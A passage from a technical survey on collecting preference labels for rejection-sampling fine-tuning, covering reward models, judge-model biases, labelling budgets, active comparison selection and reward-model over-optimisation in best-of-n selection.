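Choosing the slightly worse of two similar responses does little harm to a training set. Errors matter more when one response is clearly better, and the reward model chose the worse response in about one in five of those pairs. The researchers also prompted GPT-4 to act as a judge on the same test, and it agreed with annotators on 58.6% of all pairs. The reward model's accuracy was still rising with the number of labels when Meta had used its whole dataset.

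The labels arrived in weekly batches. Before training each new version of the language model, the developers collected comparisons of the latest version's responses and retrained the reward models to keep them accurate. They included some responses from the previous version so that they could also use the labels to check whether the model had improved.

The developers generated candidate responses with only the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. They used the best reward model available at the time to select one response per prompt, then fine-tuned models of every size on the selected responses, so the smaller models needed no separate selection.

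Touvron and colleagues plot the best and the median reward among n candidates, for n up to 100. As n grows, the median stays level while the best keeps rising, and they read the gap as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. This gain in score may not be a gain in quality, because the same reward model both selects and scores the response. For a model that had already had preference training, the highest scores among 10 to 100 candidates came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, probably because the training had made its responses less varied. The developers therefore had to readjust the temperature between versions.

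Up to the third version, Touvron and colleagues trained each model only on responses from the previous version. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, so they added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training data. This took little extra work because those responses had already been selected. They report that the change solved the problem, but they give no figures and do not establish the cause.

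Meta used rejection sampling alone until the fourth version. After that, it trained each rejection-sampled model further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, before sampling again. According to Meta's reward models, the third version, trained without PPO, already beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. But those reward models came from the same labelling effort that had guided the third version's training. When people compared the finished 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, the result was nearly even, with Meta's model winning 36% of the time and tying 31.5%.

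### A reward model trained on clicks

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when the language model changes. They work at ByteDance on Cici, a chat assistant that suggests three questions users could ask next. They took preference labels from users' clicks, counting a clicked suggestion as better than one the user ignored. Seven weeks of use gave 950,000 such pairs. Because users tend to click whatever comes first, the researchers kept only cases where a user had skipped a suggestion to click one further down.

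For rejection sampling, a model already trained with SFT wrote 50 candidate suggestions for each conversation. The reward model ranked them, software removed near-duplicates, and the top three became the training example. In a seven-day test on live traffic, the resulting model's click-through rate was 30.4% higher than that of a prompted model without fine-tuning, while SFT alone had raised it by 24.7%. Selection and further training together therefore produced about 4.5% more clicks than SFT alone. Without a model trained on randomly chosen candidates, it is hard to tell how much of this gain came from selection. The reward model measures preference only by what people click, and people may click suggestions that aren't useful. The only people involved other than users were six experts, who reviewed a judge model's ratings during evaluation.

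An 8-billion-parameter reward model agreed with users' clicks on 67.5% of pairs from four weeks after the training period, no worse than on pairs from the training period itself. On suggestions from the model that had gone through one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, agreement fell to 58.6%, which cut the reward model's advantage over guessing by about half. A 32-billion-parameter reward model did only slightly better, at 60.1%. Some of the drop may reflect harder choices, if the fine-tuned model's suggestions were closer in quality.

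A simple calculation gives an idea of what this costs. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions. The selector's accuracy on pairs then determines the correlation ρ between score and quality:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The average quality of the pick is ρ times what an error-free selector would achieve. In standard deviations above the model's average response, this gives:

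| Accuracy on pairs | ρ | Pick from 4 candidates | Pick from 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.03 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| 67.5% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.18 |
| 58.6% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

A reward model that is right 67.5% of the time and chooses from 50 candidates does better than an annotator who is right 75% of the time and chooses from four. At 58.6% accuracy, it does worse and would need nearly 200 candidates to match the annotator. Because scoring is cheap, a reward model can make up for lower accuracy by choosing from more candidates, but this works much less well once the model is out of date and its accuracy has dropped.

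The calculation overstates the benefit of large candidate sets because it assumes that errors are random. The errors of Cici's reward model followed patterns. After a request to define honesty for first-grade pupils, it scored "Make it more specific" at 2.34 but "Make it more concrete" at only 1.22. Such quirks are more likely to determine the selection when there are more candidates, which is how over-optimisation begins.

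ByteDance can refresh its labels without paying annotators, because users go on clicking after each update.

### Judge models

Because a judge model needs no preference training, developers have nothing to retrain when the candidates change.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) is the best-known early comparison with human labels. It studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which is RLHF with a judge model in place of the annotators. The judge, PaLM 2 L, was the largest of a family of Google models. It received a forum post and two summaries, wrote a short explanation of which summary was better, and then answered "1" or "2". The researchers used the probabilities of these two tokens as the label, so a label could be a 60% to 40% split instead of a single choice. With its best instructions, the judge agreed with annotators on 78% of pairs, in a test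 limited to pairs where the annotators had been confident.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimated the cost at $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, or about 11 times as much. The AI figure is based on two GPT-4 calls of about 890 tokens each at 2023 prices. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's annotation price of 11 cents per 50 words, for a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the judge. At Lambert's more recent prices, a human label costs over 100 times as much as an AI one.

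Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on AI labels and another on human labels, then used each for reinforcement learning. People preferred summaries from the system trained with AI labels to those from the SFT starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the system trained with human labels. After a correction for length, these figures fell to 59% and 61%. In a direct comparison, people liked the two systems equally. On a test of harmless dialogue, 88% of responses from the system trained with AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the system trained with human labels.

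For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with unseen human choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. Yet the final models were equally good, so a selector's accuracy on pairs is only a rough guide to the quality of the model it will produce. The experiment used reinforcement learning rather than rejection sampling, and its tasks were easy by current standards. It also still relied on human labels to help choose the judge's instructions and on human verdicts to decide the final comparison.

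A judge can also grade candidates one at a time. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Two candidates that would both get an 8 can then score 7.8 and 8.3. Grading one at a time suits rejection sampling because eight candidates take eight calls, while comparing every pair takes 28.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias. By contrast, a judge model at temperature 0 returns nearly the same verdict every time, so any bias it has affects the whole training set. The difference is one of degree, because annotators can also share a bias, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human feedback eventually.

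Judge models and people can differ more in how often they declare a winner than in which response they favour. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a small blind comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning. By majority vote, four judge models gave the trained model 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses. Non-expert human annotators gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, leaving about 40% of cases undecided. Among decided cases, the trained model won 83% with the judges and 85% with the people. In rejection sampling, the selector has to choose even when responses are close. If it chooses by length or layout, the trained model will produce more of the length or layout it favours.

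### Order bias

The position of a response in the prompt can also settle a close case. Lee and colleagues gave each pair of summaries to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. A judge that decides on content should pick the same summary both times, but all three sizes of PaLM 2 often picked the same position:

| Judge | Picks the same position both times | Position it favours in those cases |
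|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS, the smallest | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 L, the largest | 18% | First, 94% of the time |

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better than C when A comes first, and 40% when A comes second. The average is 60%, so A wins. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the average is 50% and the pair is a tie. Averaging removes the advantage of position but adds no information about the summaries, so a judge that relies mostly on position will return many near-ties. Asking twice also doubles the number of calls, from 28 to 56 for all pairs among eight candidates.

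Some developers repeat the question more often and randomise the order of the responses. To train a reward model for helpfulness, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) asked a judge model about each pair four times, with the positions assigned at random. It averaged the four scores and kept only pairs whose responses differed by more than 1 point, which gave 66,000 pairs. If each assignment was an independent coin toss, about three pairs in eight were judged twice in each order, and about one in eight was judged in the same order all four times. Asking twice in each order would balance every pair with the same number of calls.

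Sampling a judge model's verdict repeatedly without reordering the responses may not help. When Lee and colleagues averaged verdicts over 16 explanations sampled at a temperature of 1.0, the judge's agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 72.8%. They showed the judge the responses in both orders in each case, so the extra explanations had no position bias left to correct and may have been worse.

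### Selecting for correctness

DeepSeek used its helpfulness reward model for reinforcement learning, but in the rejection-sampling stage of training R1, a reasoning model, it selected responses mainly for correctness. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. Programs checked answers where fixed rules were enough. For other prompts, a judge model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the response matched a reference answer. Filters also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, leaving about 600,000 examples.

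People could hardly have done this work. The 395,285 mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens. At roughly three words to four tokens and 240 words a minute, reading one takes 19 minutes, and reading all of them once would take about 125,000 hours, not counting the rejected candidates.

R1's training set also contained about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks outside reasoning. For these, the developers followed the procedure for DeepSeek-V3 and reused part of its data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an earlier model wrote the responses and annotators verified that they were accurate. Approving or rejecting a response for correctness takes much less reading than picking the best of n. Preferences influenced R1 mainly through the reward models used in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

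A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. If a model guesses at random on a question with four options, at least one of four candidates will be right 68% of the time. Tencent's developers guarded against this when they trained a model to help robots understand and act on what their cameras show. As *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) explains, they sampled four candidates per question from a version that had been through reinforcement learning, and applied three filters:

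- The final answer had to score above a threshold on the same automatic check that the developers had used as a reward, such as the distance between a predicted point and the correct one.
- A judge model rated the reasoning and rejected candidates that were incoherent, repetitive or unsupported by the image.
- The developers favoured questions on which the surviving candidates agreed, since agreement makes a lucky guess less likely.

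About a million examples passed. The developers then returned to the model from before SFT and reinforcement learning and trained it on these examples, together with the remaining questions that had only direct answers. Continuing from the version trained with reinforcement learning would have preserved its narrow range of responses. They ran this cycle only once. The final model scored an average of 8.4 points higher than its predecessor across 38 tests, but it also had new data and a different architecture, so the gain can't be attributed to selection alone.

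The first filter measures correctness, and the second measures reasoning quality against a judge's written criteria. Neither measures what users prefer. People had earlier annotated videos of social interactions and helped produce the few tens of thousands of reasoning examples that trained the model to reason before answering.

Correctness can also be used to select attempts at whole tasks. *Marathoner* (2026) describes training for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Kimi K3, a stronger model than the one being trained, attempted tasks from a set of 53,000. An attempt counted as successful only if the result passed all the unit tests, which are small programs that each check one aspect of the work. The developers kept 40,820 successful attempts and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on them. The selection itself required no human judgement,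 but unit tests can't distinguish an elegant solution from a clumsy one that also passes.

Some tasks have no correct answer but do have features that a program can check. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how the general-purpose Chinese model of the same name was trained to make better presentation slides. The developers wrote reward functions based on common structural and visual properties of slides, used them for reinforcement learning, and then reused them to filter examples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If only a few pages of an otherwise good presentation had defects, the developers masked those pages instead of discarding the whole example. The filter uses rules as a proxy for human preference. Human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to those of its predecessor, GLM-4.5, in 67.5% of comparisons. This supports the training as a whole but doesn't show how much the filter added, because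 the same rules were also used in reinforcement learning.

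## How to spend a limited labelling budget

Developers with a fixed labelling budget have to decide who gives the labels, what kind of label to buy and which responses to have labelled. In the most relevant experiments, which date from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained reward models, added DPO after SFT, or simulated the labelling without a language model. None of them trained a model by rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone, so applying their findings to rejection sampling is an inference.

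### Human and synthetic data for the same money

Earlier comparisons of human and AI labels, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, used the same number of examples for each. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology instead spent the same amount of money on each. They trained three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

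The human data came from existing sets of comparisons, mainly HelpSteer3, for which annotators compared chatbot responses under written guidelines, and TL;DR, a 2020 set of judgements on summaries. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 generated prompts, each from a different random persona, and two responses to each prompt. Qwen3-32B judged every pair 32 times with the order of the responses randomised, and the majority verdict became the label. Each base model then went through SFT on the preferred responses, followed by DPO on the same pairs. Another judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with reference responses.

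Banerjee and colleagues priced a human example at $1.30. A synthetic one cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, so the same money bought very different amounts:

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

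Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within a few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness even fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think data quality limited the improvement, because one small model wrote every response and one judge labelled them all.

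Up to $1,000, HelpSteer3 left the models close to where they had started. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well before training, and human data made it worse before making it better:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
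|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Developers who buy a few hundred human-labelled examples should therefore check that the model hasn't lost a skill it already had.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. With $13,000 to spend, Banerjee and colleagues put between 95% and 99% of the money into human data. At 95%, the remaining $650 bought about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness examples, compared with 9,500 human ones. Llama's mixed runs on summarisation scored between 52% and 56%, below both the human-only and synthetic-only runs. For Qwen on helpfulness, some mixed runs slightly beat the best human-only result, but the averages did not. The researchers split the money by a fixed ratio, without choosing which examples most needed human labels, so their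 results don't rule out a benefit from using human labels more selectively.

### What the price comparison measures

The experiment is better evidence about which dataset to buy than about who should label the data. The human and synthetic sets contain different prompts and responses, and SFT trains a model to imitate the responses, so a set with better-written responses can produce a better model even if its labels are no more accurate. For example, training on SHP, a third human source that infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, left all three models below their untrained baselines. The researchers suggest that votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments are poor models for a chatbot's replies.

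To isolate the effect of the labels, people and a judge model would have to label the same pairs. Lee and colleagues did roughly this for reinforcement learning, and people liked the two resulting systems equally. Banerjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on randomly chosen synthetic responses. Their base models had little training in answering requests, so training on Tulu 3's responses may account for much of the gain, regardless of which of its two responses the judge preferred.

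Because a language model decided the win rates, the results could favour text that other language models had written and labelled. Two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, an agreement rate of 72% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) puts the number of judgements needed to detect a preference at about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, so detecting a true win rate of 56% would take about 731 judgements. The check therefore shows that the judge's verdicts resemble human ones, but it is too small to exclude a modest bias.

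The judging instructions may also have mattered, because they told the judge to prefer a short, tidy summary to one that was longer than the original post or repeated itself, even if the short one covered somewhat less. Models trained on the human summaries wrote 213 tokens on average, compared with 92 for those trained on synthetic ones. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on mixed data wrote the shortest summaries, at 37 tokens, and did not win.

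The researchers used a price of $1.30 per example for every human dataset, including the Reddit votes, which nobody had paid for. The figure comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful responses. Using a single price is a less serious weakness than it seems, because prices between $1.00 and $1.60 led to the same conclusions. The price would have to fall to 4 cents for 10,000 human examples to cost only $400.

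Synthetic examples could be much cheaper. Judging accounted for over 98% of their price because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. On helpfulness, an average of 92% of the votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote per pair would have made the labels only somewhat noisier while cutting the price of an example to about a twentieth of a cent. Developers could instead spend more on a stronger generator and judge, which might improve on the best performance that synthetic data reached here.

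Every run included DPO, which is the most important limitation of these results for rejection sampling. DPO also learns from the rejected responses, which rejection sampling discards. The results don't show how much the SFT stage contributed by itself, and in AlpacaFarm, SFT on the better of two responses lowered the model's win rate. The results do support starting with synthetic data selected by a judge, which costs a few hundred dollars to try. Developers can then find out how far it improves the model before they pay for human labels to improve it further.

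### Demonstrations or preference labels

People can also write responses instead of comparing them. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) did more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs to find how best to divide a budget between written responses and comparisons. The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples. In each run, 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples were demonstrations for SFT, and the rest were preference pairs for DPO.

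With fewer than 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone worked best. With larger budgets, a higher share of preference pairs gave better results. On summarisation, helpfulness and school mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as training on 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often replied with a bare answer, and DPO penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour, so it didn't reliably teach the model to write out its steps in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first fixed this and improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

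These results are based on equal prices for a demonstration and a comparison. That may be roughly right for ordinary human work, since Raghavendra and colleagues cite $0.50 to $1.00 for a written response and Lee and colleagues' figure of $0.67 for a comparison. But the specialist answers written for OpenAI cost about $200 each, while comparing two candidates at the same $100 an hour, with three and a half minutes for each, would cost about $12. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that demonstrations were worth buying only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons. Expert prices therefore strengthen the case for comparisons once the model has had some SFT.

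Rejection sampling falls between demonstrations and preference pairs because it turns preference judgements into SFT examples. Picking the best of eight candidates takes about four times as much reading as comparing a pair, so a selected response costs more than a pair but far less than an expert's demonstration. This suggests having people select a small set of responses for the first SFT stage and then spending the rest of the budget on pairs, which is roughly what GopherCite's developers did. This is still an inference, because the demonstrations in these experiments came from people or capable models, whereas a weak model's eight candidates may include nothing worth copying.

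Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, treat a related choice mathematically. Two AI models each propose a value for every item in a dataset. A researcher can pay 1 unit to learn which proposal is closer to the truth, or ρ units to learn the truth itself, which also settles which proposal is closer. With a budget of B, the constraint is

$$\rho \, n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{preference}} \le B$$

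If the budget B is 10,000 units, a true label costs 5 and a preference costs 1, the budget buys 2,000 true labels, or 1,000 true labels and 5,000 preferences. Preference-Calibrated Active Learning uses a small labelled sample to estimate how informative each kind of label would be for different items. It then sets the probability of buying each kind to minimise the variance of the final estimate.

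The proof shows that some true labels are always necessary, because with preferences alone the estimate doesn't settle on the right value, however many preferences the researcher buys. Whether preferences are worth adding depends on how much information they give for their price. The method estimates statistics and doesn't train language models. The test on real data estimated the relationship between hedging and politeness in online requests. But the reason for needing true labels also applies to rejection sampling, because comparisons can't reveal an error that every candidate shares.

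### Fewer pairs, checked by people

Buying more pairs helps only if the labels are good. Skywork AI's developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets to train the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In a test with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model. Paying people to label that many pairs would cost $1.2 million even at $0.10 each, the lowest price the developers give. By contrast, about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of that early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best previous open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

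The developers used people to guide the labelling of a much larger set. Annotators first labelled a small collection of pairs. In each of eight rounds, the developers tested the current reward model on the human-labelled pairs, looked for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones it found difficult, and had a group of language models label those. The prompts for these models included similar pairs that people had already labelled. If the reward model gave the annotators' choice a probability p, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

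$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A mistake led to eight new pairs, a narrow success at p = 0.55 led to four, and a confident success at p = 0.9 led to one.

In a separate test of the first round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while having people do the filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points. How the annotators worked made an even larger difference:

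| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good response needed | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three groups of pairs used for this test already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. Annotators who only read two responses and picked one therefore produced little or no measurable gain. The larger gains came from people who checked facts and had code run, which presumably takes longer per pair.

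These scores measure how well reward models rank responses, and the developers found that models with higher scores on one popular test often didn't score higher on others. The most relevant test for rejection sampling is choosing the best of several responses, on which the 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.5 and GPT-4o scored 66.1. The comparison between people and language models is more likely to be out of date, because the developers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time for large-scale labelling, and current judges may achieve a gain much larger than 0.1.

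### Asking about the most informative comparisons

If every comparison costs the same, developers can save money by skipping those whose outcome they can already predict. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose a rule for this called Swiss InfoGain. It borrows from Swiss tournaments in chess, where players with similar results meet in each round. The first round uses random pairs. After that, the algorithm estimates the probability p that one item beats another and favours pairs with the highest value of

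$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is largest when p is 50%, and close to zero when the result is almost certain. With the Bradley-Terry scores fitted earlier to the four summaries of the letter, the values are:

| Pair | Chance that the first wins | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 67% | 0.22 |
| C and B | 67% | 0.22 |
| A and B | 80% | 0.16 |
| B and D | 80% | 0.16 |
| C and D | 89% | 0.10 |
| A and D | 94% | 0.06 |

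An annotator's time would go first to comparing C with A or B, and hardly ever to comparing A with D.

In a simulation of 100 items with hidden true values and noisy comparisons, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to estimate the values better than Swiss InfoGain did, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer comparisons.

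The saving would probably be much smaller for rejection sampling. In 2,500 comparisons among 100 items, each item appears in 50 on average, whereas annotators usually see a candidate response once. All 100 items can also be compared with each other, while candidate responses are compared only with others for the same prompt. The rule aims to estimate every item's value, but rejection sampling needs only a good response to train on. Close pairs such as A and C are the most informative, but people also disagree on them most, and mistakes on them do the least harm. The algorithm also needs the results of one round before it can choose the next round of comparisons, which adds to the delays of human labelling.

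Evidence from a real labelling task is also discouraging. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* tested four rules for choosing which TikTok comments to label for hate speech. None reliably beat random choice, whether people or language models gave the labels. Choosing the comments the classifier was least certain about came out ahead most consistently, but only by a small margin. Classifying short comments differs from comparing responses, but this rule uses the same principle of seeking labels where the model is unsure.

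### Sending only some comparisons to people

Developers can have a judge model label most comparisons and pay people only for those it is likely to get wrong. HyPER (Miranda et al., 2025) learns which comparisons to send to people and which to leave to AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) applies the same approach to a harder problem, in which different people want different responses. A model predicts each person's choice between two responses from a short profile of that person, and a limited budget pays for collecting some of the actual choices.

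Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, estimates the error in each prediction by consulting three stronger models. If the original model gives the first response a probability p of being preferred, and the stronger models' average is μ, the expected squared error is

$$s = \mu\,(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)\,p^2$$

If the original model assigns a 90% probability to someone preferring the first response, but the stronger models assign only 40%, the score is 0.49. If all the models assign 50%, the score is 0.25. This method therefore selects the first case for labelling, because the original model is confident and probably wrong, whereas a rule based only on that model's uncertainty would select the second.

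Ding and colleagues trained models by DPO with true labels for 20% of the comparisons and predicted labels for the rest, then measured how well each model predicted people's choices. Their method achieved 75–86% of the gain from using true labels throughout, compared with 50–59% for the best competing method and 40–49% for requesting true labels for the most uncertain predictions. In absolute terms, the advantage over the best competing method was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

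The true labels in this experiment were synthetic preferences attached to invented people, and real annotators may not resemble those people. Thirteen human raters ranked some of the models' responses by how well they suited the invented people. The average rank (1 is best) was 2.30 for models trained with the selected 20% of labels, 2.31 for full labelling and 2.75 for a random 20%.

For rejection sampling, the same rule could determine which prompts need a human selector. A judge would pick the best candidate for most prompts, and people would pick it for prompts where stronger judges disagreed with that judge. But careful routing may matter less when judge labels are plentiful. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studied how to choose comparisons for people and judges, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models'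 answers. At every human budget, the relative advantage of its selection rule shrank as the budget for judge labels grew.

### Correcting a biased judge

A small number of human labels can also help correct for the judge's bias on pairs that nobody checks. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and prefers the longer response in 70% of them. People label 500 of these pairs and prefer the longer response in 55%, while the judge prefers it in 70% of those 500. Subtracting the 15-point difference from the judge's overall figure gives an estimate that people would prefer the longer response in 55% of all 10,000 pairs.

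The 500 human labels alone give the same figure, but less precisely. If the judge and the people differ only in those 15% of pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points for the human labels alone and 1.7 points for the corrected estimate. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 900 human labels. The judge saves more labels as its agreement with people improves, because there is less to correct.

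Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{judge}}^{\text{all pairs}} - \left( L_{\text{judge}}^{\text{checked}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{checked}} \right)$$

The bracketed term measures how much the loss changes when the judge's labels replace human labels on the checked pairs. If those pairs come from a different model, the method also gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current model's responses.

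They tested it on summaries with a small judge model that they had deliberately adjusted to favour length, so that it agreed with the target labels only 63% of the time. The figures are win rates against reference summaries, with a margin of about 1.1 points:

| Pairs with target labels | Both kinds of label pooled | Judge's labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
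| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Correcting the judge with 10% of the target labels worked about as well as pooling 30%, and needed nearly 3,000 fewer labels in this set of 14,764 prompts. Using only target labels still did better, at 81.6%.

This test used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human annotators, and the same model decided the win rates. With a different model as the final judge, the 10% and 30% results were again nearly equal, at 72.5% and 72.9%. But labels from many human annotators would probably be less consistent than one model's, and that noise would make the correction less precise.

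Applying the correction to rejection sampling would change the training method. When a person and the judge picked different candidates for a checked prompt, the corrected SFT loss would raise the probability of the person's choice and lower that of the judge's, whereas ordinary SFT only raises probabilities. The corrected loss would keep falling as the judge's choice became less likely, so it would need some limit to keep training stable. It would be more conventional to use the same labels to correct the reward model or judge before it selects any training data.

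### Whose preferences the budget serves

A rule that reduces the number of labels needed also determines whose preferences those labels represent. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average accuracy can leave one group's needs unmet, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's. Their method therefore includes two settings. One gives extra weight to a group the developers want to prioritise, such as students for an AI teaching assistant. The other favours people whose preferences the model currently predicts badly.

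These settings strongly affected the training data. With a budget covering 20% of comparisons, doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people sent them more than a third of the questions. The accuracy of their labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell on average and for the worst-served people. Adding a strong preference for badly served people reduced these losses. The chosen group still gained about 4 points compared with equal treatment, and the average fell by no more than 0.2 points.

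After training, the differences almost disappeared. The researchers compared four combinations of settings on two datasets, and each measure of how well the model predicted the preferences of people in its training data varied by at most 0.13 points between combinations. Choosing questions with their method instead of at random improved each measure by at least 0.37 points.

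## Faults that selection can reinforce

Picking the highest-scoring candidate always raises the selector's score, but it improves the responses only if the higher-scoring candidates are actually better. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, because selection favours responses that the selector overrates.

Choosing from more candidates lowers quality only if the scoring errors favour particular kinds of response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that if a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Generating more candidates may then waste money, but it doesn't lower expected quality.

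Suppose one response in a thousand has a flaw that causes the reward model to score it above every sound response, though its true quality is three standard deviations below average. The reward model ranks all other responses perfectly.

| Candidates | Chance that the set contains a flawed response | Average quality of the pick, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
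| 64 | 6% | 2.0 |
| 256 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

If a reward model always selects responses with a particular flaw, each extra candidate raises the chance that a flawed response is chosen. If the flaw appears in about 1 in 1,000 responses, a developer who checked 200 random responses would have only an 18% chance of seeing it. Repeated rounds increase the risk, since five rounds with four candidates each are in theory equivalent to one round with 1,024.

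### The best-of-n curve

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the true quality of the chosen response changes as n grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, used them to pick the best of n responses, and scored the picks with the large model.

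The true score rose, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fitted the results:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

α measures the initial benefit of selection, and β measures the damage from over-optimisation. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000.

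The decline is slow because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the score peaked at 64 candidates, it would not return to its starting level until there were nearly 900,000. A single round with 10 to 30 candidates is therefore unlikely to do much damage unless the reward model is very poor. But three rounds with 30 candidates each are equivalent to one with 27,000 if the reward model stays the same. No model was fine-tuned on the selected responses, so the curve describes potential training data rather than a trained model.

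Larger reward models and more labels both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference.

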